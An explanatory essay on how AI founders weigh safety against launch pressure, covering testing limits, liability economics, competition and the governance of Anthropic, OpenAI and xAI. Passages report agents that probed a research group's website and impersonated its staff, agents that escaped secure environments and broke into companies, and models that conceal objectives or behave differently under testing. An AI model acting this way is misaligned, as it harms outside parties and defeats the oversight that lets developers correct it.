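# How founders of AI companies have handled safety risk in their products

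## What founders decide and why AI products are hard to test

AI companies sell systems that write, talk, draw, program and, increasingly, take actions on other people's computers. Some of these systems fail in ways that hurt people. In a company's early years, its founders mostly decide how much of that risk to accept, and at some of the largest AI companies they still do.

The choice usually comes up when a product works but nobody yet knows how it fails. Take a small company with a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Its founder has already made two decisions that affect safety, perhaps without thinking of them that way: what to build (a chatbot that gives advice, rather than one that finds the right leaflet) and for whom (anyone with a phone, rather than pharmacists). Now the founder has to decide how long to test and when to launch, and later, perhaps, whether a failure is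 bad enough to withdraw a product people rely on. The early decisions largely determine how hard the later ones will be. For example, a worried parent is less likely than a pharmacist to catch a wrong dose.

### The companies and the people who run them

*Founder control* means a founder's power, through votes, board seats or position, to decide what the company does over others' objections. In a startup of ten people, position is often enough, but in a large company founders need formal legal arrangements. Anthropic, the laboratory that makes the Claude models, filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. The filing creates a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company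 of their own. This control has little to do with ownership, since Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns only about 2% of Anthropic, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*. The co-founders' control is limited because a separate trust elects most of the board, and if most of the co-founders cannot agree on a vote, their share's votes follow the split in the public's votes.

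Two people familiar with the plan told The Information that the extra votes are meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). That insulation protects a founder who wants to delay a product for safety reasons while investors want revenue, but it equally protects a founder who wants to launch while everyone else is worried. Anthropic is not unusual in having more than one class of stock, which usually leaves founders with most of the votes. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had this structure, according to a count by the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites.

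The companies that matter here are young startups and large laboratories whose founders still run them. The large laboratories include Anthropic and Meta, which trains its own models and is still headed by Mark Zuckerberg. A *model developer* trains its own AI model, while an *application builder* makes a product on top of a model someone else trained. Most startups are application builders because developing a leading system from scratch is so expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, estimates the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. The company with the medicine chatbot rents its model. Its founder can write instructions for the model, filter its output or change supplier, but cannot retrain the model and probably does not know what data it was trained on.

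### Release early, repair later

Founders come to these decisions having heard the standard advice for software startups, which since about 2009 has been to release something small quickly and improve it based on what users say. Eric Ries, the entrepreneur who named this method the "lean startup", called the small release a *minimum viable product*, meaning the smallest set of features that will get early adopters to respond. In Stanford eCorner's *Building the Minimum Viable Product* (2009), he advises founders to take what they believe the minimum is, halve it three times, and build a missing feature if customers complain about it. Ries argued that early adopters forgive a good deal and that the worst outcome is that nobody cares enough to complain. The product need not even exist, since Nivi (2009), who interviewed Ries that March, observed that a minimum viable product was often a Google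 ad or a single slide, which a founder could put together in a day or a week.

This is good advice for ordinary software, because a founder's greatest danger is spending years on a product that nobody wants, and only customers can show whether they want it. *Why the Lean Start-Up Changes Everything* (Blank, 2013) describes two of Blank's Stanford students who wanted to build robotic lawn mowers. They talked to more than 100 customers in ten weeks, learned that golf courses did not value the idea, found that farmers badly wanted a way to kill weeds without chemicals, and had a prototype weeder ten weeks later. Cloud services and free software had also cut the cost of developing a program from millions of dollars to thousands, so a team could afford to be wrong and try again. Blank's evidence is his experience of hundreds of startups, not a controlled comparison. He claims only that the method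 reduces failures across a portfolio, and says it would be too grandiose to claim that it makes any single startup more likely to succeed.

*Blitzscaling* is a related but more aggressive practice, which LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Chris Yeh set out in their 2018 book of that name. In an interview with Fortune (2018), Hoffman defined it as putting speed ahead of efficiency even under uncertainty, and accepted that a company doing so will spend its capital inefficiently. It will also hire with less discipline and act before it knows such things as how much it costs to win a new customer. Hoffman argued in Greylock's *Blitzscaling From Startup to Scaleup* that the waste is justified because the first company to reach a large scale wins, even if it was not the first to enter the market. The argument is strongest where each new user makes the service more useful to the others, as in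 a social network. In GIC's *Reid Hoffman on Blitzscaling* (2021), Hoffman treats speed as a strategic response to competition, not a goal in itself.

Both methods deal with business uncertainty, where mostly investors' money is at stake. The Lean Startup's *Methodology*, the movement's official account, tells founders to ask whether a product should be built, not just whether it can be, but "should" there means that customers want it and that it can sustain a business. Neither method requires founders to skimp on safety. Still, a founder who is cutting a product to an eighth of its size will find safeguards easier to cut than features, because early customers rarely notice when a safeguard is missing.

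### Why AI products fit the habit badly

Conventional software has a limited set of buttons and fields, and a tester can work through most of them, but a chatbot accepts any sentence in any language. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings like this, in which developers typically cannot anticipate, let alone test, every way people might use a system. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense, and safeguards can fail in a language that was rare in the training data.

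A language model's outputs also vary, because it normally picks each word with some randomness. The same question can get a sound answer one day and a dangerous one the next. Suppose the medicine chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations. A tester who runs 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need to run about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. If people start 100,000 conversations a day after launch, the chatbot will give about ten dangerous answers daily. These figures assume that the test conversations resemble the real ones, which a founder cannot be sure of before launch.

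Unplanned uses also make AI products hard to test. The same model may underlie a tutor, a sales assistant and a companion for lonely people, and a developer who tests it for one of these learns little about the others. Even a change of tone can matter. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as the more reliable versions. People like warmth, so a founder who follows user feedback may well make the product worse in a way that neither customers nor standard tests will reveal.

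Updates raise a different problem, because when a developer changes a model that it runs on its own servers, the behaviour of every product built on that model can change at once. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in a widely used model can spread to all the applications that depend on it, across health care, finance and education together. The medicine company may learn little from its March tests about the model it is renting in June. In favour of early release, a repair spreads just as fast as a fault, and a developer that runs its own model can restore the previous version. But if a developer has published its model for anyone to download, no one can recall the copies.

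Companies test AI models and products before releasing them. These *pre-release evaluations* examine what a model or product can do and how it fails. In *red teaming*, people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave, for instance by disguising a forbidden request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps. But results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They give three reasons. Many tests do not measure what they are meant to, as when a model finds a shortcut through multiple-choice questions. Good scores do not guarantee good behaviour with real people; in a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in one medical setting, models with strong scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. And no set of tests can cover every future failure. Models have also become better at telling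 a test from real use, which could hide a dangerous ability until after release. An international network of government testing institutes completed its first joint guidance on good practice only in July 2026, and questions about how to evaluate agents remain open, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

One can draw the opposite lesson from the evaluation gap. If tests predict so little, a company has to learn from real use and should start early. This is the reasoning behind iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive systems early so that the company and society can learn from their use. The strength of this argument depends on who gets hurt in the process and whether the company finds out.

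### Four kinds of risk

*Harm to the user* is the simplest case. For example, someone asks a chatbot about a child's fever, is told the wrong dose of medicine and gives it. The families who sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, alleged harm to young users. The startup habit works at least partly here, because an injured customer can complain. It works much less well when the harm is gradual and the product pleasant, because the people being harmed may be among the most loyal customers. Bengio and colleagues report that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show patterns of growing loneliness and less contact with other people.

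In *misuse against others*, the customer gets what he wanted and someone else is harmed. For example, a teenager uploads a classmate's photograph to an image generator and asks for a nude. The classmate never opened an account, so the company's usage figures don't record the harm to her and may count the episode as a success. Economists would call this a market failure, because the harm falls on the victim rather than the company. A founder who wants to know about such cases has to look for them.

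A third group of risks comes from agents acting on real systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and it can do damage before anyone reads its output. In October 2026, agents taking part in another organisation's safety evaluation probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for weaknesses and impersonated members of its staff. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, Epoch AI's own account, reports that the agents reached no private data. Worse had happened that summer, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and broke into companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). The risk from an agent therefore starts before launch, because testing it can cause harm.

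*Large-scale catastrophe* is the risk least suited to releasing early and repairing later, because there may be no later version. The usual example is a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule this out, and Anthropic's filing warns prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The evidence differs in quality from the evidence on intimate images or bad advice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that, for risks that may come with future capabilities, it consists largely of modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical argument. Yet large developers have written their most detailed rules about catastrophe. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out the test results that require particular safeguards or a halt. Most of these frameworks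 concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and give less attention to nonconsensual sexual images.

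## How money and competition shape the decision to launch

A startup fails when it runs out of cash, so its founder measures a delay by how much of the remaining cash it uses. Suppose the company with the medicine chatbot has $2m in the bank and spends $200,000 a month. Its cash will last ten months, and two more months of testing would use a fifth of it before the product earns anything. The founder also has to raise more money within those ten months, and new investors will want to see users, which the company won't have until it launches.

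A large laboratory such as Anthropic has a different problem, because it has spending commitments to meet even if it holds a model back. Anthropic had raised $141bn by October 2026 and had $131bn on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary on the company's stock market filing. But it has committed to spending roughly $800bn on computing power. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of its agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand, and that missing certain obligations could put the company in default on others. Investors have also come to expect extraordinary growth. When third-quarter revenue reached $16.8bn, up 45% from the previous quarter, Mowshowitz wrote that this "was not good growth".

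### What startup founders say about rigour and hype

Founders often have to sell to people who cannot judge the technology. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 people at 20 American AI startups about this and other outside pressures. The companies were young, having raised less than $50m or got no further than Series B, usually the second large round of venture capital. The researchers found participants online and through their own contacts. Seven of the 23 worked in health care, six in business analytics, five in fitness and wellness, and the rest in fields such as aviation and agriculture.

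The interviews followed a prepared list of topics but allowed follow-up questions. Winecoff asked people about their company's aims, its funding, what they understood by "AI" and the social or ethical implications of their work. Winecoff also asked those who built the models about data, choice of model and evaluation. When privacy law, medical-device approval and venture capital kept coming up, the researchers sought out more startups with experience of them. They then sorted the answers into five themes, including hype, scientific legitimacy and the pressure to raise funds.

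Thirteen of the 23 said "AI" had no precise technical meaning but helped them impress investors and customers. They were annoyed by competitors who used the word without doing serious technical work, but admitted to doing the same in their own marketing. One attributed the hype to fear among junior people at investment firms that in five years they would have to explain why they passed on the next Lyft.

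The participants described careful work inside their companies, including strict selection of data, tests designed for the task and, at one company, independent checks by academics. Outsiders often failed to value this. Two participants had presented the science behind their products to investors, who dismissed it as "science projects" or "high school projects". Outsiders also had fixed ideas about what counts as good accuracy. One participant said the figure had to be 90% or above, and that the company would switch measures to get there. It would count an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five guesses instead of its top three, which raises the score without changing the model.

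Another participant had used varied training data so that the model would handle more kinds of cases. The model's scores looked worse than those of competitors with more uniform data, and the company lost credibility. A customer who chose by score might well have bought the less reliable product.

Winecoff and Watkins call the gap between public claims and internal practice "concealment", a term they take from the organisational theorist Christine Oliver. The word usually suggests that a company is hiding poor work behind good claims, but these founders said they worked carefully and made crude claims in public. That account flatters them, and the researchers relied on interviews and did not test the products. Even if the account is accurate, customers rely on the claims. A clinic that buys a diagnostic tool because of an inflated score will trust it too much, however carefully its makers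 worked.

Some founders resisted commercial pressure. One company filled its website with scientific references, against the usual marketing advice, because the references attracted good early users. Another refused clients' requests that made its founders uncomfortable. Six participants were wary of venture capital. One pointed out that investors used to ordinary software may set timelines that leave too little time for data labelling and continuous monitoring. Another remembered investors at an earlier startup who wanted hype and press coverage to raise the valuation in the next round. Five had turned to crowdfunding, which left them more control. But one participant acknowledged that being able to decline money was a luxury, and a founder with ten months of cash may not have that option.

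Participants mostly supported privacy rules, and some thought that protecting privacy gave them an advantage over competitors. One company was staying out of markets with strict privacy laws for the time being. Participants were much less happy with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices in the United States. They found its process expensive and inconsistent, and some looked for loopholes or grey areas. One company gave up AI products that a participant thought could save lives, partly because of the cost of approval, and moved to a more profitable line. Another participant thought the FDA asks for fairly modest evidence, and added that customers trust its approval more than they trust statistics. Winecoff and Watkins suggest that privacy rules matched the founders' own values better. They also offer a simpler explanation, that privacy rules apply to everyone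 equally while FDA approval takes money and expertise that a small company lacks.

Winecoff and Watkins acknowledge that their 23 interviews can show that these pressures exist and how founders describe them, but not how common they are. They add that they did not reach saturation (the point at which further interviews stop yielding new ideas) on any theme. Volunteers for an academic study may also care more about science than the average founder. The study appeared in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, so it predates the rush of startups building on large chatbots. The researchers asked about pressure in general and did not measure whether any founder had cut testing short to please investors, though their findings make it plausible that one would.

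### The launch-or-wait calculation

Even a founder who knows exactly how dangerous a product is may have a financial reason to launch it. Suppose a company worth $100m has a product ready. It can launch now or delay for more testing, which would cost $10m and cut the chance of a $1bn harm from 2% to 0.5%. For society, the delay avoids an expected loss of $15m (1.5% of $1bn), so the company should wait. But the company can lose only the $100m it is worth, and the victims would bear the other $900m. Waiting therefore saves the company an expected $1.5m (1.5% of $100m), which is less than the $10m cost, so it launches.

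When a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*, because a court can order the company to pay but cannot make it pay in full. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes this in a general model of accidents. Its example is an electric utility with $100m of assets that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may also build a plant that nobody should build. For an AI company, the second error would be entering a risky line of business that it should stay out of, and testing before launch would not correct that.

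Shavell first assumes *strict liability*, a rule that makes an injurer pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under this rule, injurers with very few assets take no care, and richer ones take more care the more they own. In the example, the company waits only if it has more than about $667m to lose, since 1.5% of that is $10m. A *negligence* rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care, works somewhat better. If courts regard the extra testing as reasonable care, waiting removes the whole 2% risk of having to pay. The threshold then falls to $500m, which still leaves a company worth $100m launching without waiting.

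The calculation assumes that the owners are neutral about risk, so they treat a 1% chance of losing $100m as equivalent to a certain loss of $1m. It also assumes that any harm is of a fixed size, and that the $10m covers all losses from the delay, including those of people the product would have helped. The least realistic assumption is that the founder knows the probabilities, because tests before release predict real failures poorly and few founders could tell a 2% risk from a 0.5% one. Shavell treats care as effort rather than spending, and MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, argues that the analysis changes when care costs money. That makes little difference here, because a company that waits has $90m left to lose instead of $100m, so waiting cuts its expected loss by $1.55m instead of $1.5m.

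The example also assumes victims can show who harmed them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who cannot pay from those who are not caught. If victims could trace the harm to the company only half the time, waiting would save the company just $0.75m.

Insurance can change the founder's decision. Suppose the law requires the company to insure against the full $1bn, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. If the insurer can check whether the company did the extra testing, the premium is $20m for launching now and $5m for launching later. Waiting saves $15m and costs $10m, so the company waits. If the product cannot earn enough to cover the premium and the testing, the company drops it, which is the right decision on these figures. But if the insurer cannot check, it will charge the same either way, and the company gains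 nothing by waiting. That is worse than no insurance, because an uninsured company has its own $100m at risk. Shavell derives both results. The second is more worrying for AI, because an insurer will find it as hard as the founder does to tell whether a chatbot has been tested enough.

Few companies in this position would buy full cover voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for harm that they could otherwise leave to the victims. But compulsory insurance may shut out small companies whose products are worth having, as Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Anthropic also warns in its filing that even the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Shavell's other remedies include safety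 regulation, criminal penalties and piercing the corporate veil, in which a court disregards the company's separate legal identity and holds its owners liable.

In this example, the risk to its reputation gives the company little added reason to wait, because a $1bn harm would bankrupt it anyway. But the company would wait if customers noticed the extra testing and rewarded it with more than $8.5m in additional profit. A founder may also care about a personal reputation that outlasts the company. Reputation matters more for smaller failures, which a company survives, because customers can leave long before a court orders it to pay damages.

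### When a rival may launch first

Competition raises the cost of waiting. Suppose a rival is about to launch a similar product, and coming second would lose the company another $20m in business, bringing the cost of delay to $30m. Even a company rich enough to pay for the entire $1bn harm would launch, because waiting saves it only $15m. Liability alone, however well it works, cannot remove this incentive to launch.

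Most of the extra $20m is not a loss to society, since the rival earns it and customers still get a product. But the rival's product may be just as dangerous and reach the same people, in which case the founder who waited has given up $30m and protected almost nobody. This can be an honest reason to launch, though it is also convenient because every company in a race can say the same about the others.

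Even if no company gains by waiting alone, all of them might wait together. Anthropic takes roughly this position, as Mowshowitz reads its filing. It will let in outside evaluators on its own initiative, but it will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. In September 2026, after Dario Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its IPO to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to three sources cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). The report is evidence of competitive pressure but not of a safety lapse, because a company can time a release against a competitor without shortening any tests.

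Anthropic put off training a new model for more than a month to improve its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It did so without waiting for its rivals, which counts against the view that a company in a race will never slow down alone. But the delay also protected the company's most valuable asset, so a delay that protected only other people would be stronger evidence.

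### What Anthropic told its shareholders

A company that sells shares to the public has to tell buyers what could go wrong. Anthropic's list of risks takes up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its filing, by Nolan's count. Mills reports that the list runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent.

Anthropic acknowledges to investors that its success depends on developing the best models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and validate safety measures. It also says that its models write a growing share of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. A model with aims its developers did not intend could therefore undermine that work. Some safety techniques have become less effective because the models have become better at evading them, for instance by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warns that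 it may become less able to measure how well its models' aims match its own.

Anthropic also presents caution as a business risk. According to EconoTimes, the company warns that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that the company also expects its views on safety could bring "political backlash" or disproportionate regulation. These warnings help explain why a founder might hesitate to delay a launch, because a company with a public commitment to safety is telling its future owners that the commitment may cost them money.

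It is hard to know how much weight to give such statements. Shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk that the company disclosed, so its lawyers have good reason to list everything, and a long list does not show which risks worry the management. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The omission is partly due to the filing's purpose, which is to inform people who might lose money on the shares. Harm to others affects them financially when it leads to a lawsuit against the company, a lost customer or a new law. Similarly, in the launch-or-wait example,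 the owners do not bear $900m of the harm.

Anthropic's directors have broader legal duties than most directors because the company is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors decide how to balance these interests.

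### What investors and customers reward

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this duty could lead some investors to put a lower value on the stock. Before the filing appeared, PitchBook (2026), a research firm that serves investors, gave Anthropic a governance score of 8.0. It expected the final score to fall between 5.5 and 8.5, depending on factors such as whether the founders would have control and whether the trust that elects most of the board would keep its status. An investor could know all this without knowing how the company tests its models. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that investors ask a more pointed question, whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

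Large customers commonly send a supplier a security questionnaire and ask for an independent audit of how it handles their data. These demands can make even a careless startup improve, because the contract depends on them. But a company could meet all of them and still sell a chatbot that gives the wrong dose. In the interviews, customers who looked beyond security checked for FDA authorization or an accuracy score, and the score was easy to manipulate.

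There is still a strong case that commercial pressure makes AI products safer. A company that wants repeat business has to sell something that works, and a medicine chatbot that gives wrong doses is both unsafe and a bad product. Some of the founders Winecoff and Watkins interviewed protected privacy before any law required it. Several believed that a model that performed equally well across racial groups would sell better to international clients. Revenue also pays for testing that a poor company could not afford. Success gives a company more to lose, so in the launch-or-wait example, a company worth $800m waits, while one worth $100m launches.

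The argument is strongest when the customer bears the harm, notices it and can go elsewhere. Privacy often comes close to meeting these conditions, at least when a business customer can write its demands into a contract. The argument fails when the paying customer wants the harmful output, as with the teenager who asks for a nude image of a classmate. It also fails when customers cannot recognise good work, as the company with the varied training data discovered. Not every founder saw the reward for fairness, either. Two thought race was irrelevant to their models, and two thought racial bias was a priority only in high-stakes fields such as health care and finance.

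A successful company has more to lose from a disaster, but a delay also costs it more. Suppose delaying a model by a month cost Anthropic a tenth of a month's revenue, or about $560m, and cut the chance of a disaster by the same 1.5 percentage points. The delay would pay for itself only if the disaster would cost the company more than $37bn.

Customers sometimes demand fewer limits. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, President Trump announced in February 2026 that he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company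 asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. A startup that depends on one large customer would find it much harder to refuse such a demand.

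## Who has the power to stop a launch

In a startup of ten people, the founder can stop a launch, and usually nobody else can. At a large laboratory, several groups are involved in the decision. A product team proposes a release, safety staff test the model and report the results, the chief executive decides, and a board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders have the least direct influence, because they mostly act by electing directors.

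In December 2023, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set out a process for deciding whether to release new models. The Edge Singapore reported that a team under Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave, would study the models' dangers and send a monthly report to an internal safety advisory group. The group would send recommendations to the board and to Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder. Altman and his leadership team could then decide whether to release a model, and the board could reverse their decision.

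Madry's team and the advisory group could object to a release, but only Altman and the board could stop one. The directors also had the least direct evidence. The testers had worked with the model and the advisory group had read their report, while the directors had a recommendation based on that report. Their right to reverse a release was of little use unless somebody told them about a problem before the launch, and much of what they heard came from the executive whose decision they might reverse.

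William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years, criticises this arrangement in *Principles for the AGI Race* because the chief executive still decided whether a model was safe enough and could override the advisory group. He wants every decision that risks a disaster to involve people without a conflict of interest. Executives with a fortune at stake have such a conflict, and he thinks safety staff may too, because people who have spent years building something and making it safe find it hard to think critically about how it could go wrong.

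### The OpenAI board dispute

OpenAI already had another checkpoint, the Deployment Safety Board, made up of its own staff and staff from Microsoft, its largest investor. This panel was supposed to approve major new models and features before release. It was separate from the board of directors, which relied on Altman and his colleagues to report what the panel had approved.

Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes how the directors came to doubt what they were told. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them the panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, the company's next model. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, asked for proof and found the panel had approved only one. Microsoft also tested the unreleased model in India without the panel's approval. The independent directors learned of this only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway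 after a long board meeting.

On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Toner later said that, after years of such events, all four directors who voted to remove him had concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", according to Silicon UK. She also said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

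Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to remove Altman. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, then left the board. Altman had no controlling block of votes, so his control as a founder rested on his position and the staff's willingness to leave with him. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not have kept the company going without those employees.

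OpenAI then commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale. Bret Taylor, who became chair of the board, said the review found that Altman's removal was not about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. Taylor and another new director, Larry Summers, wrote that the review rejected the idea that any AI safety concern required replacing Altman, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

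Taylor's and Toner's accounts conflict less than they seem to. Toner mainly complained that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, not that a particular product was dangerous. A reviewer who asks whether a dangerous product led to the removal can therefore honestly answer no. OpenAI's published summary of the review attributes the removal to a breakdown of trust, which is close to Toner's explanation. But that breakdown also affects product safety, because directors cannot veto a launch over risks they do not hear about. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot see how WilmerHale dealt with the episodes involving the Deployment Safety Board.

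Some of this came up again in court after Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company and its executives in 2024. He alleged that they had broken its founding agreement by putting profit ahead of safety. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, Toner testified at the trial in spring 2026 that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If she is right, the directors would have learned fairly little from the panel's approval, even when they heard about it accurately.

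On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. The verdict therefore does not settle whether Altman misled his directors or whether OpenAI neglected safety. The judge had also kept the question of existential risk out of the trial.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee of directors, which it said would at first make recommendations to the full board on critical safety decisions. Fortune (2024) reported that its members were Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own decisions. Jan Leike had just resigned as joint head of the team that worked on controlling highly capable AI, saying management had not given the team the resources it had promised. OpenAI disbanded the team, and Fortune (2024) described the result as control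 passing to Altman and his allies.

The committee has since gained more power. In September 2024 Altman left it, and it gained the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. A year later OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, after negotiating terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under those terms the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the business. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the board of the business.

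The committee's veto is stronger on paper than the one the directors had in 2023, because the committee can use it without finding that anyone broke a rule or dismissing anyone. But the committee has the same weakness as the old board, because company leaders brief it on the tests. Its members could refuse to approve a launch until they had questioned the testers themselves, though that would take time and some willingness to annoy management.

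### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation protects directors who vote for a costly delay, since a shareholder cannot simply argue that they owed him the highest possible profit. But that status does not require directors to delay a launch. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests, so being injured by the product does not give someone the right to enforce that duty.

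The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, is the more unusual safeguard. According to Anthropic's filing, its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and can generally remove the directors they elect. Anthropic describes the trust's work as choosing directors and advising the board and leadership. The trust has no direct veto over a launch. If the trustees thought a model too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new directors would then have to instruct or dismiss the chief executive. That process is better suited to a lasting disagreement about how to run the company than to a dispute over an imminent release.

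In practice, the trust can lose its majority when one of its seats is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, describes the board in early October 2026, before the planned listing. The common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, and investors with preferred stock had elected a third director. The other four of the seven seats belonged to the trust, but one was vacant, which left three directors on each side. The chief executive breaks ties, so if the trust's three directors had voted to halt a release and the other three to go ahead, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote on his own company's launch.

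Lichtenberg lists four trustees for the trust's five seats: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the economist Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. The filing says the trustees should have expertise in fields that include AI safety, but Lichtenberg's short biographies mention no AI safety expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Good governance still helps, because trustees with no shares can ask why a launch cannot wait. But to judge the answer, they would need advice from people who understand the tests and do not report to the founders.

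Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees will receive a special class of stock that lets them vote only on certain matters. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot see all the ways others might change or dissolve the trust. But the founders' share expires if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it, while the trust's share never expires. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually, though that could be decades away.

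Anthropic's safety framework also makes one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, accountable for carrying it out. Under the October 2024 version, which has since been revised, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model that might have crossed a danger threshold could be released. Before the release, they had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the trust. Staff who thought the company was breaking its own policy could report this to the officer. These powers gave someone who might object a part in the chief executive's decision, which OpenAI's advisory group could not count on. But the officer Anthropic chose that month was Jared Kaplan, one of its seven co-founders. Kaplan may be willing to refuse a launch, but he is still a founder checking another founder.

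### Musk's control of xAI

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has even fewer people who could overrule its founder. Musk started the company in 2023, and it is now part of SpaceX, which he also founded and runs and where he has long held most of the votes. xAI began as a benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. SpaceX has nothing like Anthropic's trust, so the directors who would have to dismiss Musk for ignoring a safety warning largely owe their seats to his votes.

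Musk once sought the same kind of control at OpenAI. In early 2018 he proposed either taking a majority stake in a for-profit arm or merging the lab into Tesla. The other co-founders refused, and he left the board soon afterwards. At xAI, by contrast, an engineer who thinks a version of Grok is unsafe has to convince Musk or someone who can persuade him.

Concentrated control makes it easier for a founder to stop a launch. Musk could withdraw a product with one instruction, while Anthropic's seven founders would have to agree, at least on anything that came to a shareholder vote.

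### When founder control helps

Founder control helps safety most when the founder wants a delay that would be expensive, as in the earlier example of a month's delay that costs Anthropic about $560m. Once the company is listed, shareholders who dislike the delay can sell their shares or complain, but they cannot elect a board that would cancel it.

The same votes protect a founder who overrides a warning. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that these votes leave safety judgments to a small group, which can change its mind. A founder who held back a model when the company was ahead may feel differently after two bad quarters or a rival's launch, and no outside shareholder can hold him to his earlier position.

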